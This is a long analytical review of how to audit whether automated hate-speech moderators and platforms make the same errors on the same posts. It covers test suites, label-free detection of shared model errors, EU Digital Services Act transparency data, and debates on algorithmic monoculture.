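| SGHateCheck | Malay, Mandarin, Singlish, Tamil | 22 to 27 per language | About 11,000 | Native speakers |
| SEAHateCheck, translated cases | Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese | 22 per language | 13,579 | Three native speakers per case, unanimous |
| SEAHateCheck, model-written cases | The same four | 22 per language | 19,802 | People checked 400 |

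The multilingual suite and SEAHateCheck leave out reclaimed slurs because most of their languages have no direct equivalent. An auditor therefore can't use them to test whether moderators fail together on reclaimed slurs in those languages.

Tests from outside the training data are valuable because a model can learn its dataset's quirks. For example, Röttger and colleagues trained a multilingual model that scored 84.7 out of 100 on posts held out from its Spanish training dataset, but only 69.5 on the Spanish functional tests. The score is the average of F1 for hateful and permitted posts. If two moderators learned from the same dataset, testing them on held-out posts from it can miss flaws that both learned from its labels.

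### Swaps, factorial sets and word attribution

A counterfactual test changes the group mentioned in a sentence, and both versions must deserve the same decision. Hartmann and colleagues used only 34 word pairs that they considered neutral, and mostly short, explicit sentences, to avoid cases where changing the group also changed the meaning. If a moderator removes one version and keeps the other, one of those decisions must be wrong, even if nobody has labelled either version. If it removes both, the test detects no error, although both removals may be wrong.

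A full factorial set contains every combination of its parts, so each group appears with each phrase. This lets an auditor separate the effect of the group from the effect of the phrase, which is hard with ordinary posts, where one religion may appear more often in sentences about violence. The auditor can also see whether a model overreacts to one group only in certain phrases.

Fasching and Lelkes sent identical sentences to all seven systems, so their data show which sentences the systems agree on. To count errors, they would also need to know the right answers. The Annenberg School for Communication reported that Fasching and Lelkes were extending the study to compare the systems with human perceptions of hate speech. The right answer is fairly obvious for friendly sentences without slurs, so an auditor could already count those that more than one system wrongly flags as hate speech.

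Word attribution can suggest why moderators fail, but it is slow. Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP, a word-hiding method that needs many queries. Their analyses of Perspective and the Microsoft service took two weeks of continuous requests, even though they examined only the services' errors. *HateBench* (2025) used a related technique, saliency maps, to study what influences detectors' decisions.

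If two services wrongly flag the same post and the same word raises both scores, they may share a weakness. But hiding a word to measure its effect also makes the sentence unnatural, and a high attribution doesn't show where the model learned to react to the word. In the 2025 audit, the coders also used SHAP values to help decide what type of error each post represented. That makes the types less useful for comparing services, because two similar posts could be assigned different types when the services reacted to different words.

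### Retraining

Retraining experiments can directly test whether sharing a component, such as the labels, causes models to make the same errors. The researcher trains one set of models with the same component and another set in which that component varies, keeping everything else the same. Both sets then judge the same posts, and the difference in joint errors between the sets is the effect of sharing the component. *Picking on the Same Person* did this with shared training data, though not for moderation.

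HateCheck compared two BERT models that had the same base but were trained on different tweets. On sentences that differed only in the group named, the first model was wrong 65% of the time for women and about 26% to 31% for other groups. The second was wrong 63% of the time for disabled people and 48% for women. Röttger and colleagues took this as a sign of how much training data matter.

But the tweet collections differed in size, source and labelling, and the paper compares only one model of each kind. Copies of a model can differ just because of their random seeds, so a proper experiment needs several copies of each kind and should vary the tweets and their labels separately. Even then, the results might not apply to a commercial service, which outsiders can't retrain.

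### When models supply the right answers

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers let a strong language model, or a majority of models, decide which answers are correct. An audit that does this can't see an error that all of the models make. Suppose three moderators judge 1,000 permitted posts:

| Moderators that remove the post | Posts | "Correct" answer by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 40 | Remove |
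| Two | 30 | Remove |
| One | 90 | Keep |
| None | 840 | Keep |

If the moderators make equal numbers of each kind of error, each one wrongly removes 90 posts: 40 that all three remove, 20 that it and one other remove, and 30 that it alone removes. Its true error rate is therefore 9%. Measured against the majority decision, each appears to make only 40 errors, consisting of the 30 posts it alone removed and 10 that it correctly kept while the other two removed them. The joint error rate appears to be zero instead of 4%, and would do so however many posts all three misjudged.

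Using a separate model as the judge only partly solves the problem. The audit misses any error that the judge shares with the moderators. It can also count joint errors that didn't happen, because whenever the judge alone is wrong, all the moderators seem to be wrong together. The labels in Wu and colleagues' test of guard models mostly came from three other language models, so that test has both problems.

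A model can also introduce mistakes when it writes the test. In GPT-HateCheck, the first example of a reclaimed slur for trans people is "I love being a proud trans individual!", which contains no slur. A moderator that flags every slur could pass that test. Another generated sentence, which says that all heterosexuals "should be eradicated from society", is labelled "non-hateful" because the test was meant to contain abuse of unprotected groups. Jin and colleagues removed about a fifth of GPT-3.5's sentences with their second model, and human raters found the results to be of high quality overall. However, such a filter may also discard subtle sentences that language models tend to misread, which would be the most useful for finding shared errors.

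Asking people to review only the posts on which moderators disagree has the same problem, because reviewers will never see the 40 posts that all three moderators in the example wrongly removed. An auditor who can't have every post labeled should also have people check a random sample of the unanimous decisions.

### Proving shared errors without labels

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) looked for shared errors that an auditor can prove without knowing the right answers. They studied pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true, and they call it "false agreement" when both models accept the same false claim.

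One audit design uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is the "consistency floor", the minimum rate at which the models agree on a false claim.

In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%, while the real rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other four, both reject the true claim. Without labels, these four look exactly like correct agreement. Gorbett and colleagues proved that nobody can establish a higher floor from unlabelled answers without further assumptions.

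The researchers tested 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. The five datasets included simple facts, reading questions and film reviews, and four of them had suitable pairs of claims. At first the floor captured 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, but much of this came from the models' tendency to answer yes to everything. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds to offset this, the floor captured 30% to 78%.

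Trusting agreement between models carried considerable risk. With the adjusted thresholds, 8% to 37% of the items that both models in a typical pair accepted were false on the three harder datasets. Using the floor, one could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were false.

The researchers also tested an older method, Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent for any given true answer, so it can mistake shared errors for correct answers. For film reviews, 51 of 78 pairs of models exceeded the method's estimated maximum for false agreement.

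Two further experiments tested whether a different kind of checker would share fewer errors. In one, the researchers replaced the models' answers with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but only because the probes were more accurate, as their errors were no less correlated.

Another test compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one type of probe, mixing families reduced the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, since two fallible models will sometimes make the same mistake by chance. False agreement varied much more between individual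 pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so an auditor has to measure each pair instead of relying on the developers' names.

Finally, the researchers trained a detector to find false claims that both models had accepted. It had an AUC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on but only about 0.65 on other datasets. Reading both models' activity worked no better than reading one model's.

None of the models in this study moderated posts. A moderation audit could ask a general language model whether a post breaks the rules and, separately, whether it complies with them. That isn't possible with a classifier that returns a single score. The two questions must be worded as true opposites, or the guarantee does not hold.

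The idea also applies to counterfactual swaps, which Gorbett and colleagues didn't study. Suppose the rules require the same decision on a joke whether it names Muslims or Christians. If two moderators both remove the version about Muslims and keep the version about Christians, they must have made the same error, even if nobody has labelled the joke. Either the rules permit the joke and both wrongly removed the version about Muslims, or the rules forbid it and both wrongly kept the version about Christians.

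Suppose both moderators remove only the Muslim version in 30 of 1,000 pairs of jokes, and only the Christian version in five. They must have made at least 35 joint errors in 2,000 posts, and the difference between 30 and five suggests a shared bias in how they treat the two groups. This comparison can't detect shared errors when both moderators remove or keep both versions, so it would supplement human labels rather than replace them.

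### A design that could answer the question

An audit could combine the strengths of these methods by sending every moderator the same posts, including paired versions that name different groups, and storing every score. Most of these steps have precedents in published work.

| Part of the audit | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Same posts for every moderator, with every response stored | Proebsting and colleagues published all five services' responses |
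| Paired versions naming different groups | Garg and colleagues; Hartmann and colleagues |
| Paired versions in different dialects | Malik and colleagues |
| Human labels based on a written policy | Zheng and colleagues; the HateCheck suites |
| Several thresholds, including matched ones | Gorbett and colleagues, for true and false claims |
| Null models chosen in advance, and unrelated models for contrast | Jo and colleagues, for exams and income predictions |
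| A record of common developers and base models | Kim and colleagues, for exams and résumés |

Two further steps would be to add deliberately related moderators as a positive control and to combine all these parts in one audit of content moderators.

The annotators should include members of each group that the posts name or whose dialect the posts use, and the auditor should keep each annotator's labels. The auditor can then calculate joint errors twice, once using members' labels and once using non-members' labels. Röttger and colleagues published every annotator's labels for Multilingual HateCheck, which makes this kind of comparison easier.

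Testing each moderator at its default threshold shows what users would experience, while matching the thresholds makes the models easier to compare. For example, the auditor could use half of the permitted posts to set each threshold so that every moderator wrongly removes 10% of them, then measure joint errors on the other half. If the moderators' errors were independent, any two moderators would both remove about 1% of the posts in that second half.

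The auditor should choose several null models before seeing the results, as Jo and colleagues advise. For moderation, one model could account only for overall error rates, and another could also account for how much people disagreed about each post. If the aim is to detect a shared reaction to the group a post names, neither model should account for that group.

The audit also needs models with known relationships. Because related models can seem independent when analysed alone, the audit should include some with different developers, data and methods. It should also include relatives that the auditor has trained:

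1. Copies that differ only in their random seed.
2. Models with the same base but different labelled posts.
3. Models with different bases but the same labelled posts.

If the audit finds no correlation between the copies, something is wrong with the sample or the null model, and a finding that commercial services are independent couldn't be trusted. If the controls work, they also provide a scale. An auditor could report, for example, that two companies' services share about as many errors as two models trained on the same labels. This comparison would mean more to most readers than a correlation of 0.3, though it wouldn't prove that the companies used the same labels.

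The auditor should record everything known about the services' developers, base models, training data and any filters that the hosting company adds. This record will have gaps. For instance, three of the five services in the 2025 audit didn't even disclose the date of their model.

### How many posts does it need?

Suppose an auditor expects all the moderators to wrongly remove 3% of a group's permitted posts and wants to estimate this share to within one percentage point. For a 95% confidence interval, the number of posts is:

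n = 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.01² = 1,118

The audit therefore needs about 1,120 permitted posts per group. It would find about 34 joint errors, and the Clopper–Pearson method, which Gorbett and colleagues used for their floor, would give an interval of about 2.1% to 4.2% for the joint error rate. If the audit found no joint errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

HateCheck is too small for this. It has 1,165 permitted sentences, an average of at most 166 per group, which would give a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points.

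Comparing joint error rates between two groups takes more posts than measuring the rate for one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 3% and 5%, the auditor would need about 1,500 permitted posts for each group. This number assumes that the posts are independent, so a sample with many versions of the same sentence would have to be larger.

An audit of eight groups with 1,120 posts each would need 8,960 posts. Even a service that accepts only one query per second could score them in two and a half hours. Labelling would take much longer, about 373 hours of work if five people each spent 30 seconds on every post. At £16 an hour, the rate that HateCheck's annotators earned, the labelling would cost about £6,000. A university group could afford that, plus the cost of finding the posts, training the annotators and testing forbidden posts.

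### Leaked tests, silent updates and false alarms

Developers can train their models on public test sets, deliberately or by accident. Test sets also share cases with one another, and HateModerate contains 457 from HateCheck. When Zheng and colleagues added HateModerate to a popular open model's training data, the model's HateCheck scores improved significantly. Any HateCheck cases left in the training data would exaggerate an improvement like this.

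If every moderator has learned the test's answers, the audit will undercount joint errors. A model that has learned a wrong label will repeat it, and an audit that uses the same label will count the answer as correct. To check for this, the auditor can write new posts of the same types, keep them private and compare error rates on the old and new posts. The auditor needs to replace the posts regularly anyway, because language changes and vendors receive every post their moderators are tested on. *HateBench* found that detectors had more trouble with hate speech written by newer language models, so an old test may make a moderator look better than it is.

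Vendors can change a model without telling anyone, as Jigsaw did when it retrained Perspective. If an auditor tests one service in March and another in June, some of the apparent differences between them may come from updates. The auditor should therefore send each post to all the moderators within a few minutes. The auditor can also resend the same 200 posts every day and, if the scores suddenly change, analyse the results from before and after the change separately. Hartmann and colleagues' repeat tests gave consistent results, but other services may be less stable.

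A large audit will also produce false alarms. Five moderators form ten pairs, so comparing each pair on eight groups at three thresholds takes 240 comparisons. About 12 of these would be statistically significant at the 5% level even if the moderators shared no bias. The auditor can avoid most of this problem by choosing one main measure in advance, such as the share of each group's permitted posts that all five moderators wrongly remove at their default thresholds.

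That leaves eight estimates. To be 95% confident that all eight are within one percentage point of their true values, the auditor would need about 2,200 permitted posts per group instead of 1,120. Comparisons between pairs of moderators need extra care because the same moderator appears in several pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues tested whether a model's family mattered, they shuffled the family labels of whole models, so that every pair containing a given model changed together. An auditor could shuffle vendor or base-model labels in the same way.

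## What can outsiders check on live platforms?

Outsiders can send posts to a model's public interface to see how the model scores them, but this doesn't show what a platform would do with them. The platform chooses the threshold and decides which posts to score. It may also treat an author with past violations more strictly, send doubtful posts to human reviewers, or leave a post up but show it to hardly anyone.

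These choices can change outcomes even when the model stays the same. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them, and that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted by Tech Policy Press). Anyone who could query the same model before and after this change would have seen identical scores.

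Suppose the same 1,000 permitted posts appear on two platforms, and both use a model that wrongly flags 100 of them. The first platform deletes all 100. The second sends them to reviewers, who clear 70 and delete 30. A test of the model would suggest a joint error rate of 10%, but only 3% of the posts disappear from both platforms. If the second platform hid the other 70 from most users' feeds instead of clearing them, a count of deletions would still give 3%, although both platforms would have restricted all 100.

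### Following posts from outside

An auditor can look for convergence most directly by publishing the same permitted posts on several platforms and recording what happens to them. The accounts need similar ages, followers and histories. The auditor should also randomise the order of the posts, because one removal may affect how a platform treats the account's next post. Spam filters may also remove repeated text whatever it is about. To detect this, the auditor can publish versions that differ only in the group they name.

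Joint errors may be too rare to measure this way. If two platforms each wrongly remove 1% of permitted posts, a test with 1,120 posts would produce about 11 wrongful removals on each. If the errors were independent, we would expect 0.11 joint removals, and the chance of seeing two or more would be about 0.6%. Two joint removals would therefore be good evidence of correlation but would give a very poor estimate of its size. The method is also unsuitable for measuring under-moderation, because the auditor would have to publish real abuse.

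Users can donate copies of their posts and the removal notices they received. To show convergence, researchers need donors who publish the same text on several platforms, and they need to recruit these donors before any posts are removed. Recruiting later could make convergence look more common than it is. If 1% of users who cross-post have lost the same post on two platforms, and they are ten times as likely as the others to volunteer, they would make up about 9% of donors.

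Complaints can uncover errors. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story published by MPR News, describes hundreds of complaints that Palestinian advocates sent to Facebook during the Gaza war of May 2021. The company often admitted it had made a mistake. But complaints don't show how many posts the company judged correctly, and the Middle East Institute notes that most evidence about moderation in the region is anecdotal.

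A third method is to collect public posts and check later which ones have disappeared, as Tonneau and colleagues did with tweets. To study convergence, researchers could follow news outlets or campaign groups that publish identical text on several platforms. They would miss anything a platform removed before they collected it. They could also mistake authors' own deletions for moderation, because someone who regrets a post may delete it from every platform, which looks the same as convergence.

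Platforms have made this kind of tracking harder. Macpherson (2025), in *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?*, reports that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, and that researchers consider its replacement less informative. X restricted access to its data and raised the fees. Researchers also need to read the content that was removed. In a 2020 YouTube study that Macpherson describes, comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to be moderated, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for features such as misinformation and calls for violence.

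### What platforms report about themselves

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million users in the EU. These services must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows the platforms' own figures for precision and for recall, the share of violations the system caught.

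| | Precision | Recall | How the platform broke down the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | All 24 official languages |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | All 24 official languages |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% | 22 languages |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% | Not at all |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% | By country |
| TikTok | 98% | 94% | By country |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 86% | 0.15% | By country |

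(The paper contradicts itself about LinkedIn, stating elsewhere that its figures were by country.)

The platforms may not have measured the same things. YouTube's recall was 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for adverts, so the two figures probably use different definitions. A platform with high precision can also make many errors. If Facebook's 96% precision applied to all of the roughly 172 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative under its terms, about 7 million were wrong.

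The required figures don't show how accurate moderation is for posts about Muslims or gay people, or for posts in Arabic, which isn't an official EU language. Even perfect figures for every group wouldn't show how often platforms make errors on the same posts, because each platform reports only its own totals.

### A database of individual decisions

The DSA also requires platforms to tell users why they restricted a post, in a "statement of reasons". Online platforms must send a copy of each statement to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) called the database revolutionary because outsiders previously had little information about individual decisions. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists every field, and the table compares these fields with what a study of shared error would need.

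| Needed for a study of shared error | In the database? |
|---|---|
| Text or image of the post | No |
| An identifier for the same post on different platforms | No, only an optional product code |
| Date of the post and of the decision | Yes |
| Language of the post | Optional |
| Group the post is about | No dedicated field |
| Action taken, including reduced visibility | Yes |
| Whether software made the decision | Yes: fully, partially or not at all |
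| Model, score and threshold | No |
| Result of an appeal | No |
| Posts that the platform left alone | No |

Nobody can use the database to follow the same post from one platform to another. Every statement has an identifying code, but the code is unique only within its platform. The product code doesn't help, because it is a barcode number that the Commission added to track illegal goods, according to slides presented at FOSDEM, a software conference. Matching statements by date and category wouldn't work either, because Facebook alone submitted about a million a day on average in the second half of 2025.

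The database also omits posts that platforms wrongly left up and doesn't show which restrictions were mistakes. For access to the posts themselves, the European Commission's *General FAQ* refers researchers to the DSA's separate rules on data access. It also states that the daily files can be downloaded for only 18 months.

The information platforms do submit is often unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million statements from eight platforms with those platforms' transparency reports. The two sources should match for actions platforms took on their own initiative under their terms. YouTube reported 30 million such actions, excluding adverts, but the database contained only 170,000. X reported 21 million, and the database contained none. X marked nearly all its statements as involving no automation, although it had supposedly handled them on the day the content appeared. Facebook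 and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no statements as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues could not tell which source was closer to the truth.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of 353 million statements, found similar inconsistencies in the database's first months. In *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), Tessa, Shahi and colleagues found that the problems persisted a year after the launch. They examined 1.58 billion statements from the months around the 2024 European elections and saw no meaningful change in moderation. Either the platforms changed little or the structure of the database hid their changes.

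The database might still support an indirect test. If several platforms use the same vendor, an update to the vendor's model could change their removal rates on the same day. Researchers would need other sources to identify the vendor's customers and the date of the update. Perspective's closure will give them one such date if some of its customers submit statements.

### What leaked data revealed about Arabic

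Internal figures can be much more informative, as documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, showed in 2021. The best-known figure is that 77% of certain moderation decisions about Arabic posts were wrong, but accounts differ on which decisions. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for EFF, York and McSherry (2026) wrote that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. In January 2025, EFF had described the algorithms as wrongly flagging posts, not deleting them. The Associated Press attributed the errors to human moderators.

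Whether the 77% is a share of flags or of permitted posts matters even more. Suppose that 300 of 100,000 Arabic posts support terrorism, and that the system flags 500 posts, 115 of them correctly. Then 385 of the 500 flags, or 77%, are wrong, but the false positive rate, the share of permitted posts that are flagged, is only about 0.4%. If the system instead flagged 77% of all permitted posts, it would wrongly flag nearly 77,000. Facebook could hardly have functioned in Arabic at that rate, so 77% is much more likely to be the share of flags that were wrong.

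That would still be a very poor result, and other leaked figures are also poor. Facebook found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed, according to MPR News. The error rate for all takedowns may have been lower, since people presumably appeal most often when they think a decision is wrong. According to the documents, Facebook also missed anti-Muslim hate speech in India because it lacked moderators and filters for Hindi and Bengali. Facebook replied that it had hired more reviewers with local expertise and that on Arabic, "We still have more work to do."

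Outsiders could not have calculated these figures, because they didn't know which posts Facebook had flagged or how it had ruled on appeals. The documents concern only one company. To show that several platforms misjudge the same Arabic posts, someone would need matching records from each.

### What the law allows others to see

The DSA gives regulators, auditors and researchers some access to such records. Article 34 requires each very large platform to assess every year whether its service creates systemic risks, including risks to free expression and non-discrimination. The assessment must cover the platform's moderation systems and consider regional and linguistic differences. Under Article 37, the platform must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it meets its obligations. Both duties apply to each provider separately, and neither applies to a vendor merely because it supplies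 moderation models to platforms.

Article 35 requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, to publish a yearly report with the Commission on the most prominent and recurrent risks across very large services. The report must draw on the platforms' own accounts and other information. This comes closer to a comparison, but the Board doesn't have to test whether several platforms make errors on the same posts.

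Article 40 is the most promising route. It lets researchers approved by a national regulator obtain internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Each request concerns one provider, but researchers could send the same list of texts to several platforms and ask how each had treated any copies. To estimate error rates, they would need the copies that stayed up as well as those the platforms restricted.

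Access has been hard to get in practice. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), written before the detailed rules applied, described platforms' responses as slow and vague, and their data as poorly documented. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

Other countries offer less. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risks of illegal content and to consider users' freedom of expression, but these duties also fall on each service separately. A 2025 law allows ministers to create rules on researcher access. The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA. In 2025 its Federal Trade Commission asked the public about "censorship" on several platforms, but Macpherson expected it to receive mostly anecdotes that its staff could not verify. The Century Foundation has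 argued that neither US nor European law empowers regulators to correct biased moderation, and that the DSA could even enable such bias.

Recent enforcement has concentrated on reporting tools and scam adverts rather than differences in error rates between groups or languages. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta to give users easier ways to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Three days later it reached a preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests that Meta exchange warning signals with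 banks and other trusted organisations.

The clearest published findings on language come from bodies that Meta funded or hired. The consultancy BSR, which had access to company data, concluded in 2022 that Meta had over-moderated Arabic posts and under-moderated Hebrew ones during the previous year's conflict. The Oversight Board later found that Meta treated "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", too broadly and removed posts that didn't glorify violence. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* calls for continual checks of how well automated systems work for the users most at risk.

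York and McSherry make eight recommendations, six for companies and two for governments:

- Use automation to help human moderators, not replace them.
- Disclose when and how automation affects decisions.
- Audit automated systems regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones, in languages with little training data and for marginalised communities.
- Let users appeal to a human and explain the context.
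- Assess the effects of moderation on human rights and publish the results.
- Audit outside vendors by the same principles.
- Governments should not require automated moderation, directly or in effect.
- Governments should not dictate technical choices in order to favour or suppress particular speech.

Auditing vendors is the recommendation most relevant to shared error. But if each customer audits the vendor separately and keeps the results private, nobody will learn how many platforms removed the same post.

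### Privacy, gaming and cost

Platforms have reasonable grounds for withholding some of this information. A post's text can identify its author, and the DSA forbids personal data in the public database. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which examined what the statements record, therefore doesn't treat gaps in the statements as a defect of the database. Replacing the text with a digital fingerprint would allow matching across platforms, but anyone with a copy of the post could then look up whether a platform had restricted it. Approved researchers could instead do the matching in a secure system and publish only totals. Some platforms also say that privacy limits what they can report. Google attributed possible double counting of YouTube's users to privacy protections, and Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts.

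A second worry is that people will use the data to evade moderation. A spammer who knew the threshold could rewrite a message until it scored just below. For this reason, the DSA lets a platform ask regulators to amend a data request that would create serious security weaknesses or expose trade secrets. This is a strong objection to publishing live scores, but a much weaker one to giving approved researchers a record of last year's decisions. Researchers can use that record to count joint errors without knowing any threshold.

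Cost matters most for small platforms, which may have nobody to prepare the data. Very large platforms already submit hundreds of millions of statements and pay for yearly audits. Labelling enough test posts would cost about £6,000 in total if the auditors of all these platforms used the same posts, but the DSA doesn't require them to.

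## Is shared error worse than the same amount of scattered error?

Suppose researchers did match removals across platforms and found many permitted posts that had vanished from all of them. Each platform could reply that its own error rate was low, and that users had lost no more posts in total than they would have if the errors had been independent. To show that the overlap is itself a harm, a critic needs an argument like this:

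1. At a given error rate, correlation doesn't change the number of wrongful removals, but it concentrates them on fewer speakers.
2. It is worse for one speaker to lose every outlet than for several speakers to lose one outlet each.
3. Correlation therefore adds harm even if no moderator becomes less accurate.

The first step holds for posts, as the example of five platforms showed, but not always for speakers. Suppose 100 people each write ten permitted posts, and every platform uses a moderator that wrongly removes the same 100 of the 1,000 posts. If those errors fall at random, the average person loses one post everywhere and keeps nine. If the moderator instead removes posts in a dialect that only ten people use, those ten could lose everything they write. Correlated error shuts people out only when it depends on something lasting about them, such as their dialect or usual subject.

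### How many outlets does a post need?

The second step depends on what a post is for. For example, three platforms might hold 70%, 20% and 10% of a speaker's audience, and each might wrongly remove 100 of the same 1,000 permitted posts.

| To succeed, the post must stay up on | Failures if errors are independent | Failures if errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Any one platform | 1 | 100 |
| The platform with 70% of the audience | 100 | 100 |
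| All three platforms | 271 | 100 |

A witness who wants a video of police violence to be available somewhere needs only one platform, so identical errors are much worse for her than scattered ones. A council candidate whose voters all use the largest site faces the same risk either way. A warning about contaminated water has to reach the users of all three sites, so identical errors are better. The average post loses 10% of its possible audience in every case. Correlation therefore adds harm when reaching some people is worth much more than reaching none, and when a speaker's audience can follow her to another site.

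For some forbidden posts, scattered errors are worse. If someone publishes another person's private photographs, the victim suffers if even one platform leaves them up. If three platforms' moderators each miss 10% of such posts independently, 271 in 1,000 stay up somewhere, compared with 100 if the moderators all miss the same ones. Scattered errors can be less harmful when someone is harassed on a particular site, because the target may be able to move to a site that catches the posts the first one missed.

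### Can a more accurate shared model make things worse?

The argument so far holds error rates fixed, but decision-makers often adopt a common model because it is better than their own. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can still make them collectively worse off. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each picks the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and if that ranking wrongly puts the best candidate last, neither hires her.

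A small example using one of the paper's ranking models shows how this happens. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order divides its probability by 2 for a firm's own evaluator and by 2.2 for the algorithm. The evaluator therefore ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm 60.2%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

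| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both choose it, each gets 1.239 instead of the 1.241 it would get if both kept their own evaluators. The best candidate also goes without a job 12.4% of the time instead of 11.6%.

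The losses in the paper's examples are modest too. In one, the total value of the people hired fell by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard ranking model, sharing had no effect at all. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that firms choosing freely achieve at least half of the best possible total, as long as every source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources can break that condition without limit, the loss can also grow without limit. Biased moderators may break it, for example by consistently ranking a permitted joke with a reclaimed slur as worse than a coded insult.

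The hiring result doesn't carry over to moderation because it depends on the second firm being unable to hire the person the first has taken, whereas a platform that keeps a post doesn't stop others from keeping it. Platforms with the same rules make fewer errors in total if they switch to a more accurate shared moderator, but they may wrongly remove more posts from every platform at once. With the three platforms above, independent moderators make 300 wrongful removals per 1,000 posts and remove one post everywhere. A shared moderator with half the error rate makes 150 wrongful removals but removes 50 posts everywhere. Anyone who prefers the independent moderators must think that keeping 49 posts from being removed everywhere is worth 150 extra wrongful removals.

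### When does exclusion wrong someone?

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, give a reason to care about those 49 posts. They first argue that a single decision doesn't wrong anyone just by being arbitrary, by which they mean badly suited to the decision-maker's own aims. A lender that turns away good borrowers for a silly reason loses money, but it has no duty to its applicants to run its business well. It does wrong them if the reason is their race, and perhaps if it had promised to use other criteria.

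An arbitrary reason for refusing a loan becomes a moral problem when most lenders apply it. Shutting a person out of a large part of an important area of life requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't provide one. If the exclusion is very broad, even a rule that serves the lenders' aims may not justify it. Creel and Hellman argue that the seriousness of the wrong depends on how much of the area is closed to the person and how important that area is. The people excluded need not belong to any recognised group. An algorithm could have equal error rates for men and women, and for every race, and still misjudge the same individual every time.

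Creel and Hellman's examples are hiring and lending, which differ from speech. Platforms publish rules and people write with them in mind, so even one wrongful removal looks more like a broken promise than an arbitrary loan denial, though Creel and Hellman doubt that relying on announced criteria is usually enough to create a right. Posts also vary enormously in importance. Their argument is strong for someone who can't discuss her own abuse on any platform, but weak for someone who occasionally has a joke removed.

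Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the exclusion argument, at least for hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing may change which ten. The number stays the same because a firm whose favourite has already taken another job moves down its list and hires someone else.

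They give the same answer for groups. Separate algorithms don't necessarily protect a group, even though they are unlikely all to rank its members last. A candidate can miss out even if every algorithm ranks her second, because each firm may have a different favourite. Sharing an algorithm can make a group's exclusion more likely, less likely or no different, depending on which biases the algorithms have.

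This reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms would leave fewer people out if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, but they object that this assumes extra jobs. Moderation does work with thresholds, and no quota limits how many posts a site can keep. Their closest example to moderation is film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. They concede that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people in that case.

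They expect competition to soften the effect, because nobody would watch the last of several identical ceremonies. Platforms might similarly attract users by keeping content that their rivals remove. The paper doesn't discuss moderation, and whether platforms do this enough to matter is an empirical question.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that fairness requires giving everyone a chance. Some candidates are better than others, so perhaps the jobs should go to the best. Unlike job candidates, permitted posts all have the same claim to stay up, and a platform could leave them all up. If some mistakes are unavoidable, spreading the risk evenly seems fairer than imposing all of it on the same people.

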